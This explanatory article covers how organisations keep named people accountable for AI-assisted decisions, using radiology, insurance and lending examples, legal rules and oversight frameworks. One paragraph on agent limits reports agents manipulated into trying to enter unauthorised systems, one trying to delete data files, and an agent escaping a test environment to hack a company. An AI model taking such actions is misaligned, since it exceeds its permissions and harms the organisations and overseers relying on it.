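# Augmented-intelligence operating models: how organisations keep people accountable for critical AI-assisted decisions

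## What an augmented-intelligence operating model is

An augmented-intelligence operating model is a way of organising work in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps an organisation handle more cases while named people remain accountable for the decisions. "Augmented intelligence" means using AI to strengthen human judgement rather than replace it. An "operating model" defines who does what to deliver a service, in what order and with which tools, and who steps in when something goes wrong.

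A hospital might use software to help read head scans. An emergency doctor orders a CT scan for a patient who may have bleeding in the skull. The software analyses the images, outlines any suspect region, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves worrying scans up the queue. A radiologist then examines the images with the patient's history in mind, accepts or changes the software's recommendation, and signs the report. The radiologist is the *reviewer*, the person who examines a model's recommendation on a single case and can change it. A signed report that departs from the recommendation is an *override*, which may be right or wrong. Somebody else, perhaps the clinical lead for imaging, is the *accountable owner*, the named person who answers for the whole process, including scans they never saw.

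If the hospital also let the software clear low-probability scans on its own, those would be *straight-through decisions*, which take effect without a person examining the case. The accountable owner would answer for them too. A loan officer who works from a model's credit recommendation is in much the same position as the radiologist, and so is the manager who answers for the lender's automatic approvals.

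### Where the idea comes from

Long before such software existed, Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a close partnership between people and computers. Licklider, a psychologist, had tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six speech experiments to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He proposed that computers do this preparatory work, while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the very improbable situations for which the machine had no routine. His evidence was thin, as he admitted, because he had studied only himself, but the division of labour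 he proposed is recognisably the one in the radiology department.

The word "augmenting" came to prominence with Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the United States Air Force. Engelbart used it to mean increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect at a large screen designing a building on a hillside, while a computer "clerk" works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. His account of the augmented system is more useful here. It includes a trained person, tools, language and working methods, and he expected a change in any one of them to require changes in the others. By that account, a hospital that installs scan-reading software but leaves its procedures and training alone has changed only one part of the system.

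Licklider and Engelbart were interested in what people could achieve with a computer. The concern with who answers for the result has a different and more obscure origin. A page attributed to a 1979 IBM training course said that "A computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer "must never make a management decision". The evidence for the page's origin is weak. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivists searched for the presentation but could not find it. IBM's website nonetheless attributes the line to an IBM training manual, at the top of Bonderud (2025), *AI decision-making*.

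These are two separate reasons for keeping people involved, and only one depends on human skill. Licklider divided the work according to what each party did well, and he did not expect that division to last. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and guessed that the period of partnership could run for 10 years or 500. The 1979 sentence is about accountability. If a computer cannot be held to account, that remains true even when it becomes more accurate than the people around it. An operating model that keeps a radiologist only because radiologists read scans better than software will lose its justification once they no longer do. Keeping a person to answer for the outcome would still be justified, but the model would then have to show what that person's involvement adds.

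IBM later made augmentation a company principle. A statement reposted in SwissCognitive's *Cognitive Computing* (2017) said the purpose of the company's AI was "to augment human intelligence" and that such systems should stay within human control. According to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, Rometty, then chief executive, spoke of "a symbiotic relationship" between people and machines, which is close to Licklider's own phrase. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* combines capability with accountability, stating that this kind of AI "maintains human responsibility for decisions, even when supported by an AI system". IBM's most recent wording extends the purpose of augmenting human capabilities to technology in general. These are all a vendor's statements of intent, and they don't cover operational details such as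 how many scans a hospital radiologist should look at, or for how long.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes a research tradition in which AI may act as a collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. Some researchers in that tradition object even to calling AI a "teammate", because they think treating software as a colleague invites a loss of control.

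### Task, oversight, accountability and liability

People who set up these arrangements often use one word, usually "responsibility", for four different things. The differences become clear in a case where the software gives a low haemorrhage score to a scan that shows a bleed, the radiologist signs a report calling the scan normal at the end of a long shift, and the patient comes to harm.

*Doing the task* is reading the scan. The software and the radiologist both took part in it.

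*Overseeing* is a person's assigned job of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. The radiologist had that job for this patient, and a senior colleague who audits a sample of reports each month has it for the department.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision, answer for it and bear its consequences. Most scholars start from Bovens's definition, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes in full. It describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, lists five elements that must all be present: the actor, the forum, the standards for judging the conduct, the process for calling the actor to explain, and the consequences for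 the actor. In the hospital, the clinical lead might have to explain to a safety board why the department used the software on such scans and how it checked the results, while the radiologist would explain the reading. The software can generate an explanation on request, and the hospital can withdraw it, but it does not meet the last requirement because it has no career, licence or money to lose.

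*Liability* is the legal responsibility that a court or statute assigns. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as a part of accountability, but designers of an operating model are safer keeping the two separate, because they can fall on different people. Traditional doctrine holds the clinician liable for a misread scan, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains, but the software's developer, its manufacturer and the hospital may now share that liability. Radiologists disagree about who will bear it. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

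Liability can also discourage good oversight. American experiments suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI recommendation (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A radiologist who knows this has a personal reason to agree with the software, even though the hospital wants a reviewer's independent judgement.

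An organisation can make someone accountable for a decision they did not properly understand. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates accountability from authority, meaning permission to commit the organisation, and describes how a person can hold both and still decide without the information they need. For example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, yet the analyst's doubts and assumptions may have dropped out along the way. Hill has not tested this theory, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever a reviewer sees a score and not the evidence behind it. Spreading accountability widely does not solve the problem. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed,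 warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability", which is why the definition at the start of this section requires named people.

### Two layers and three kinds of oversight

The head-CT case comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. They must monitor the system and intervene when needed, and they succeed if harm becomes less likely and less severe. Under this definition, a radiologist who happens to notice an odd result while doing something else is not providing oversight.

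The framework has two layers. The *task layer* consists of the goal of finding a bleed, the software, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the clinical protocols and computer systems around them. The *oversight layer* is for monitoring the task layer. It has its own goal (reducing the risks of the task), people, tools such as audit logs, and organisation, which includes the time the hospital sets aside for checking. The overseers therefore watch more than the software. If radiologists start signing reports too quickly, that is a fault in the task layer even when the software has not changed.

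The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who reads a scan with the software's help is working in the task layer, but when she decides the software is wrong and overrides it, she is overseeing. Combining the roles makes staffing easier but is hard on the person, who has to use a tool and distrust it within the same few minutes.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of oversight, which work at different speeds and on different evidence.

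| Kind of oversight | Who does it in the head-CT case | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | The software's output on one scan, beside the images, the history and earlier scans | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke or neurosurgery team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports and reporting times, at set intervals and after incidents or updates | Recalibrate or retrain the model, redesign alerts, change procedures, suspend use |
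| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

In each kind of oversight, the overseers repeat the same steps: they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and monitor the effect. The kinds also depend on one another. Suppose the software begins to mistake harmless calcium deposits for blood. The radiologist on duty overrides each false alarm, which keeps each patient safe but leaves the fault in place. A governance committee can limit the software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it, only after radiologists report the pattern and a safety officer sees the false alarms accumulate across hundreds of scans. With real-time oversight alone, the hospital would keep correcting the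 same error indefinitely. It still needs real-time oversight, because with systemic oversight alone it would learn about missed bleeds only after the patients had gone home.

"Effective" has three levels in this framework. At the least demanding level, people take over when the software fails or reaches its limits. Detecting errors is harder because people must spot a wrong output that looks like all the others. The highest level is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people correct the bad outputs and rely on the good ones so well that people and software together outperform either alone. An organisation should know which level it is promising, because a team able to take over during a breakdown may still be poor at catching a plausible mistake.

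The evidence for the framework is limited. Its creators filled in a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head-CT diagnosis, and found that doing so revealed design faults. In the hiring case, it showed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. This is good evidence that the template helps people think, but they did not study whether departments that use it harm fewer patients. They also acknowledge that bad oversight can be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

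### More output, the same attention

In 1960, Licklider saw computer time as the scarce resource. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so he wanted many people to share it. Now the reviewer's time is scarce, because a model can produce recommendations at almost any rate an organisation will pay for, and one reviewer has to check many of them.

Radiology shows why organisations accept the bargain anyway. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* noted in 2022 that the number of CT scans that need reading is growing faster than the number of radiologists, and past studies put radiologists' rate of errors and discrepancies at 3 to 5 per cent. Help is therefore welcome, but it increases the flow of cases without increasing *review capacity*, the reviewer time available in a period at the depth of review required. Software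 teams face the same limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the capacity to review code does not grow because AI agents write more of it, and recommends using automated monitoring to direct reviewers' limited attention while a named person still makes the final decision.

A more accurate model does not necessarily remove the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%. The remaining errors are also rarer, and human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare things. Handing the checking to another AI system does not solve the problem either, because somebody must then verify that system, and the final check falls to a person with limited time.

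*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that a shortage of reviewers will not slow the work down until checking catches up. In its economic model, the cost of automating a task falls much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result, which gives organisations a standing incentive to deploy without verification and let hidden risks build up. This is a theoretical result, but any manager with a backlog will recognise the temptation. Cases start to go straight through because the reviewers have run out of time, even though nobody has judged them safe to leave unexamined.

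## Deciding which decisions need a person

An organisation can sort its decisions before it deploys the model, so that its backlog doesn't determine which ones a person reviews. It lists the decisions, asks the same four questions about each, checks what the law requires, and then chooses what part people will play.

### Sorting the decisions

A health insurer might use AI to file documents, pay routine claims, flag possible fraud and recommend whether a requested treatment is medically necessary. Its list needs a line for each decision rather than each piece of software, because one model can inform decisions of very different weight, such as approving physiotherapy and refusing surgery. The list should also include things that staff may not think of as decisions, such as the order in which cases reach them, holding a payment while someone makes enquiries, or another company's score that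 they nearly always follow.

The insurer should also record what the software can access. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, distinguishes a system's materiality (its importance to the firm's operations and legal obligations) from its risk (the features that could cause harm). An agent with an unimportant filing job can still do serious damage if it can open every member's medical records.

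Whether a decision needs a person depends partly on how severe an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. If the insurer pays a $40 claim twice, it can take the money back from a later payment, but if it wrongly refuses cancer treatment, approving the treatment three months later does not restore the lost time. In its response to the Board's consultation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed measuring how long a firm needs to detect, contain and reverse an erroneous action. These measurements are a better guide than assuming that staff can always correct mistakes.

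Whether a decision needs a person depends partly on whether somebody would otherwise detect an error in time. A member whose payment is too small will probably phone. But a lender learns only which of its borrowers default, not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an insurer is in the same position with most of the treatments it refuses. The insurer also has to ask who could detect the error. If a physician with the full file cannot tell a wrong recommendation from a right one, sending her the case delays the decision without making it safer.

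One test is whether the case depends on a value judgement. If a singer asks for a more expensive treatment because the standard one could damage her voice, more data will not settle how much that risk should count. An organisation can make some value judgements once, in a general rule that software applies, but a person has to look at the case when the relevant facts are too varied to list beforehand. The choice of what a model predicts can also hide a value judgement. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score, and warns that a probability can make an irreversible choice look more settled than it is. A model may estimate a patient's chance of surviving an operation, but it can't determine what her life afterwards will mean to her.

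Whether a decision needs a person depends partly on whether those affected can appeal. They must know about the decision, understand the reason and get an answer before the harm occurs. Even a working appeal system catches few errors if people don't use it. KFF, an American health-policy research group, found that patients and doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of the requests that private Medicare plans refused in 2023, although insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. Ji identifies a more basic limit: an appeal usually starts after the institution has fixed what counts as a good outcome, so the applicant can contest the result but not that definition.

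A decision needs a reviewer before it takes effect if an error would be severe, irreversible and unlikely to come to light. This holds however easy the decision is to appeal, so these answers can't be added up into a score. A decision that depends on a value judgement no general rule can settle also needs a reviewer beforehand. If errors would be mild, reversible and quickly noticed, decisions can take effect without prior review, with checks on a sample. For the insurer, the result might look like this.

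| Decision | Severity and reversibility | Detection in time | Value judgement | Appeal | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a document | Mild, reversible | Likely, when staff open the file | No | Unnecessary | Straight through, with spot checks |
| Pay a routine claim in full | Mild, mostly recoverable | Likely, when accounts are reconciled | No | Rarely needed | Straight through up to a set amount |
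| Hold a claim for suspected fraud | Serious if the member cannot pay for care meanwhile | The member notices the delay but may not know the reason | Sometimes | Possible if the insurer explains the hold | A person confirms or lifts the hold quickly |
| Refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary | Severe, often irreversible | Unlikely | Often | Possible, but few people use it | A physician decides before the refusal takes effect |
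| Make an exception to the policy | Varies, can be severe | Unlikely | Yes | Possible | A person decides, and the model only gathers the papers |

AI Forum NZ's *Define Human Oversight Points* also tells organisations to consider a system's speed and complexity, which mainly affect whether anyone can detect an error in time. The insurer has to repeat the assessment when circumstances change. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often start by using AI for unimportant work and extend it to critical work as they grow comfortable with it. An assessment from the pilot stage won't cover the later use.

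### The legal minimum

The law removes some of this discretion. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data.

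The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having somebody click "approve" at the end. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had produced their score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the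 bank would not have the information to give one.

The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a lender's own model if loan officers almost always follow its score. A lender should therefore check how often its officers depart from the score before treating their involvement as a safeguard. It should also check the current wording of Article 22, because the European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025.

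Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the Act separately requires logs. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who this person is, and the Act does leave that choice to the organisation. Nor does Article 14 generally require a person to approve each decision, so an organisation can comply while letting many decisions take effect without approval.

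These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Under Article 113, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which generally include medical software such as a head-CT reader. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that it is in force.

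Lenders have the earlier date because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender could therefore run an old credit model well past 2027 without meeting Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

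The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and when judging this the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. For many decisions, then, British law requires human involvement after the decision rather than before it, so the protection depends on how many people appeal.

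California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The ban doesn't cover approvals, which matches the difference in harm, because an unnecessary approval costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health. Since the ban covers delay, an insurer also can't avoid it by letting software leave a request in a queue.

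### Six forms of oversight

Once an organisation knows which decisions need a person, it has to decide what that person will do. The Financial Stability Board describes six common forms of oversight. The last column of this table applies the four sorting questions to each form.

| Form | What people do | The Board's example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim | Severe or irreversible errors that a reviewer can detect, in numbers the team can handle |
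| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps with monitoring | Staff acting on automated alerts | More cases or systems than people can watch unaided |
| Human on the loop | Intervene at intervals or when needed | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer becomes frustrated | Mild, reversible errors with recognisable exceptions |
| Human in command | Set the system's autonomy and limits | Agents with a high degree of autonomy | Work with too many steps for anyone to approve each one |
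| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict it | Disabling algorithmic trading | Errors that build up quickly, where stopping is safer than continuing |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct decisions | A customer appealing a loan refusal | Decisions about people who will know that something went wrong and have time to act |

An organisation will usually combine several of these, because a kill switch can stop a trading program that is losing money by the second, but a patient whose insurer has already refused treatment needs a way to appeal. The Board suggests human approval for health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed, but approving a small claim is a very different decision from refusing an operation. If an insurer sent both to the same reviewers, they would spend much of their time on cases where an error hardly matters.

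Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, found a more serious gap in the Board's forms of oversight, which don't distinguish oversight that is independent of the AI system from oversight that depends on it. In the Board's account of a human on the loop, for example, a person might step in when the AI's reported confidence in its output is low. That trigger would miss wrong outputs with high reported confidence. An organisation can partly close this gap by reviewing some cases at random and by using triggers that don't come from the model, such as the size of a payment or a customer complaint.

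The Board published its final guidance in October 2026. It asks for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval (The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and exposure (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026).

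### Setting limits for agents in advance

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps, and may not produce a single recommendation that a reviewer can accept or change. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, which is why the Board favours human-in-command oversight for agents.

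Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines requests, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she might as well do the work herself. If she looks only at monthly patterns and the agent has been disclosing unpublished results, she will find out after the damage is done.

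Their solution is to move most of her effort to before and after the agent's work. She first specifies the rules, constraints and values the agent must follow, and the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to her. The agent then plans and acts within those limits. Afterwards, or when one of the conditions stops it, she examines the logs and the agent's stated reasons and revises the limits for the next round. She still intervenes in individual cases, but under conditions she set beforehand.

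The insurer might allow a claims agent to request missing documents and prepare payments of up to $500, forbid it to change a member's bank details, and require a person to step in whenever two documents conflict. It would also need to cap the agent's daily total, because a thousand payments within the $500 limit could still add up to a large loss.

A manager who delegates to an employee can leave much of this unsaid. Employees learn an organisation's expectations from colleagues and training, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent offers no reliable equivalent, so the person it acts for has to make those expectations explicit. The Board seems to have reached a similar view. The Express Tribune reports that its draft guidance recommended treating agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the idea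 and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Baum and colleagues argue that limits set in advance can fail at four points: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The insurer might forget to mention bank details, its engineers might turn a sound rule into faulty instructions, the agent might break the rule, or the person who reads the logs might miss the breach. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not show that organisations using this method suffer less harm.

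A written instruction is a weak limit on an AI agent unless the agent's permissions enforce it. DIGIT reports that in one of the Financial Stability Board's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Board suggests giving agents the minimum access they need, keeping them away from payment systems unless a person executes the transaction, and requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a set value.

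### When the model is more accurate than the person

This assumes that human involvement improves decisions, which may not be true. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presented a study comparing the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians. The study was published in *Science* that October. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Differences that large give a hospital reason to ask whether a physician's override would usually make the diagnosis worse.

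Physicians can't physically examine a simulated patient, notice that she is hiding something, or watch her condition change overnight. Each simulated case has a known answer, whereas many people in a real clinic have no clear diagnosis or no serious illness. Treatment decisions also depend on what the patient wants, not just on a correct diagnosis. These limits of simulated cases are reasons to run trials with real patients, but they don't show that the physicians would outperform the AI.

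The study also compared the system with physicians, while a hospital designing a review needs to know what happens when a physician checks the system's work. A reviewer can be less accurate than the model and still improve the result, if they catch enough of its errors and leave its correct answers alone. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of the model's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects), and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If all errors are equally costly, review improves accuracy only when

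*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If a model is wrong in 17 of 100 cases, as MAI-DxO was on the hardest set, and the reviewer wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct answers, the reviewer adds about four errors and has to catch at least five of the 17 to reduce the total. If the model is wrong in only two of 100 cases, the same override rate adds about five errors, so review increases the total even if the reviewer catches both of the model's mistakes. As a model improves, reviewers need to override it more selectively, and at some point a hospital does better to have them review only cases where the model is weak or an error would be especially harmful.

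Accuracy is therefore a good argument against making a person approve every case. This argument is weaker when a case depends on a value judgement, because there may be no correct answer. Accuracy also does not override a legal duty such as California's or remove the need for an accountable owner.

### When people cannot do the oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Research on reviewers' errors supports much of that conclusion. Green argues that the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend, promise that an official will check the results, and blame the official when something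 goes wrong.

Private companies can use a reviewer's signature in the same way. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was accurate, a physician reviewed every refusal, but the review did almost nothing for patients.

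The law has moved beyond simply requiring a person. Article 26 requires competence and authority, the test in British law is whether the involvement was meaningful, and California specifies what the physician must consider. The Financial Stability Board wants overseers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and wants firms to assess whether their oversight is effective. These improvements only partly answer Green, who had already considered rules that call for meaningful human input, because a rule can give reviewers the authority to reject a recommendation without making them any better at recognising a wrong one.

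Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency justify using it at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. This is not a recommendation to run algorithms without people. A private insurer has no voters to consult, but its board can require the same evidence from the accountable owner and refuse permission if it is missing.

Assigning a reviewer to a decision marked as needing a person is therefore acceptable only if a trial shows that reviewers can catch the errors in question in the time they will really have. If the insurer's physicians cannot identify wrongful refusals under those conditions, the insurer should give them more time or better information, restrict the software to approvals, or keep it out of those decisions.

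## Naming who answers for the decision

Somebody has to order that trial, read the results and keep the software out of use if the reviewers reject it. Unless the organisation names that person beforehand, the claims department and the technology team may each leave the job to the other. Naming one person is not enough, because nobody can run a process, examine its cases, test its model and then judge their own work. The organisation therefore has to divide these jobs among an accountable owner, reviewers, independent validators, the supplier and the board, and write down what each answers for.

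### Dividing the work at a lender

If a lender buys a model that recommends whether to approve personal loans, the executive who runs lending should be its accountable owner. That executive sets the sales targets, hires the reviewers and decides how many recommendations take effect without review, and so can change the conditions that lead to bad decisions. A head of data science could have the model retrained but could not give reviewers another ten minutes per case.

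Reviewers answer for the applications they examine. They should be able to show that they looked at the evidence and had a reason for each decision. They don't answer for applications that never reached them, or for a queue too long for anyone to examine properly.

The lending executive has a conflict of interest, because more loans usually mean a better year. This is the main reason to have the model tested by validators who neither built it nor profit from its use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls their work "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Lenders can easily overlook standing, but without it the lending executive can ignore even an independent validator's report. Under the guidance, the rigour of the work matters more than the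 validators' place on the organisation chart, so a small lender could hire an outside firm, provided that someone inside oversees it.

The supplier answers to the lender, under a contract, for delivering what it promised, but the lender still answers to a refused applicant. Suppliers often keep their code and training data secret, but the Federal Reserve still expects a bank to understand a bought model's design, data and performance, and to keep checking its results. The contract therefore has to give the lender access to test the model, notice of changes and help with investigating complaints.

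The board decides whether to use the model and how much harm from errors the lender will tolerate. It also appoints the owner. Internal audit can tell the board whether everybody else is doing their job, without repeating the validators' tests.

| Matter | Who answers for it | Who does the work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in lending, and how much harm to tolerate | Board | Accountable owner, who prepares the proposal | Internal audit |
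| Straight-through decisions, staffing and reviewers' targets | Accountable owner | Lending managers | Validators |
| A single reviewed application | Reviewer, for the examination; accountable owner, for the conditions | Reviewer | Senior underwriter, on a sample |
| The assessment of whether the model works | Head of validation | Validators | Internal audit |
| A bought model's performance in use | Accountable owner | Supplier, which answers to the lender under its contract | Validators |
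| Stopping the model | Accountable owner | Anyone the owner has authorised | Board, afterwards |

Most disputes will arise over single reviewed applications, the only row in the table with two names under "who answers". The reviewer is responsible for the failure if they had the full file, enough time and the power to disagree, but approved the recommendation without reading it, while the owner is responsible if the lender allowed only 40 seconds per application.

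### What the named person needs

A lender can fill in this table quickly, but the names matter only if the people named have the authority to stop the system, information about how it is performing, time to use that information, and no penalty for acting on it.

An easy way to test the owner's authority is to ask whose consent they would need to stop the model if it started refusing sound applicants on a Friday evening. If they would need it from a committee, or from a sales director who would lose revenue, they do not have the authority to stop it. Reviewers need similar authority over individual decisions. If they can agree with the model in one click but need a form and a manager's signature to disagree, the lender has given them a reason to agree.

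Information has to reach the owner without passing through people whose bonuses depend on it. The owner should see complaints, sample checks and the validators' objections in the validators' own words, since an analyst's doubts could disappear from any monthly report, as they do in Hill's example. One person has time to own only so many processes, and an executive named as the owner of 30 models probably can't explain most of them.

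The penalty for stopping the model is often hidden in the pay scheme. Caution reduces the bonus of a lending executive who is paid less for every day the model is off, and it lowers the ranking of a reviewer who is judged on cases closed per hour. The lender could exclude stoppages from both measures. It should also accept that some stops will prove unnecessary. If it punishes those, people will wait until they are certain, and by then many applicants may have received the wrong answer.

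These conditions have a basis in moral philosophy. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) explains that moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions contributed to the outcome (the causal condition) and that the person understood the situation well enough (the epistemic condition). Authority allows a person to affect the outcome, and information allows them to understand the situation. A person who formally has both may still be unable to use them if they lack time or would be penalised for acting.

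### The British system of personal accountability

British finance has the most developed legal rules for naming who is responsible. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. According to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, a firm must ensure that its key decision-makers hold designated functions and must allocate prescribed responsibilities among them. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities.

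The regime's central duty requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulation, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator has to prove that the manager did less than someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to do. For example, a head of lending might breach the duty by ignoring months of warnings about wrong credit decisions, but one wrong decision would not show a breach.

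A case that did not involve AI shows how the duty works when a firm relies on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed and supervised the outsourcing adequately. An executive who accepts an AI supplier's assurance that a model is ready without asking for evidence takes a similar risk.

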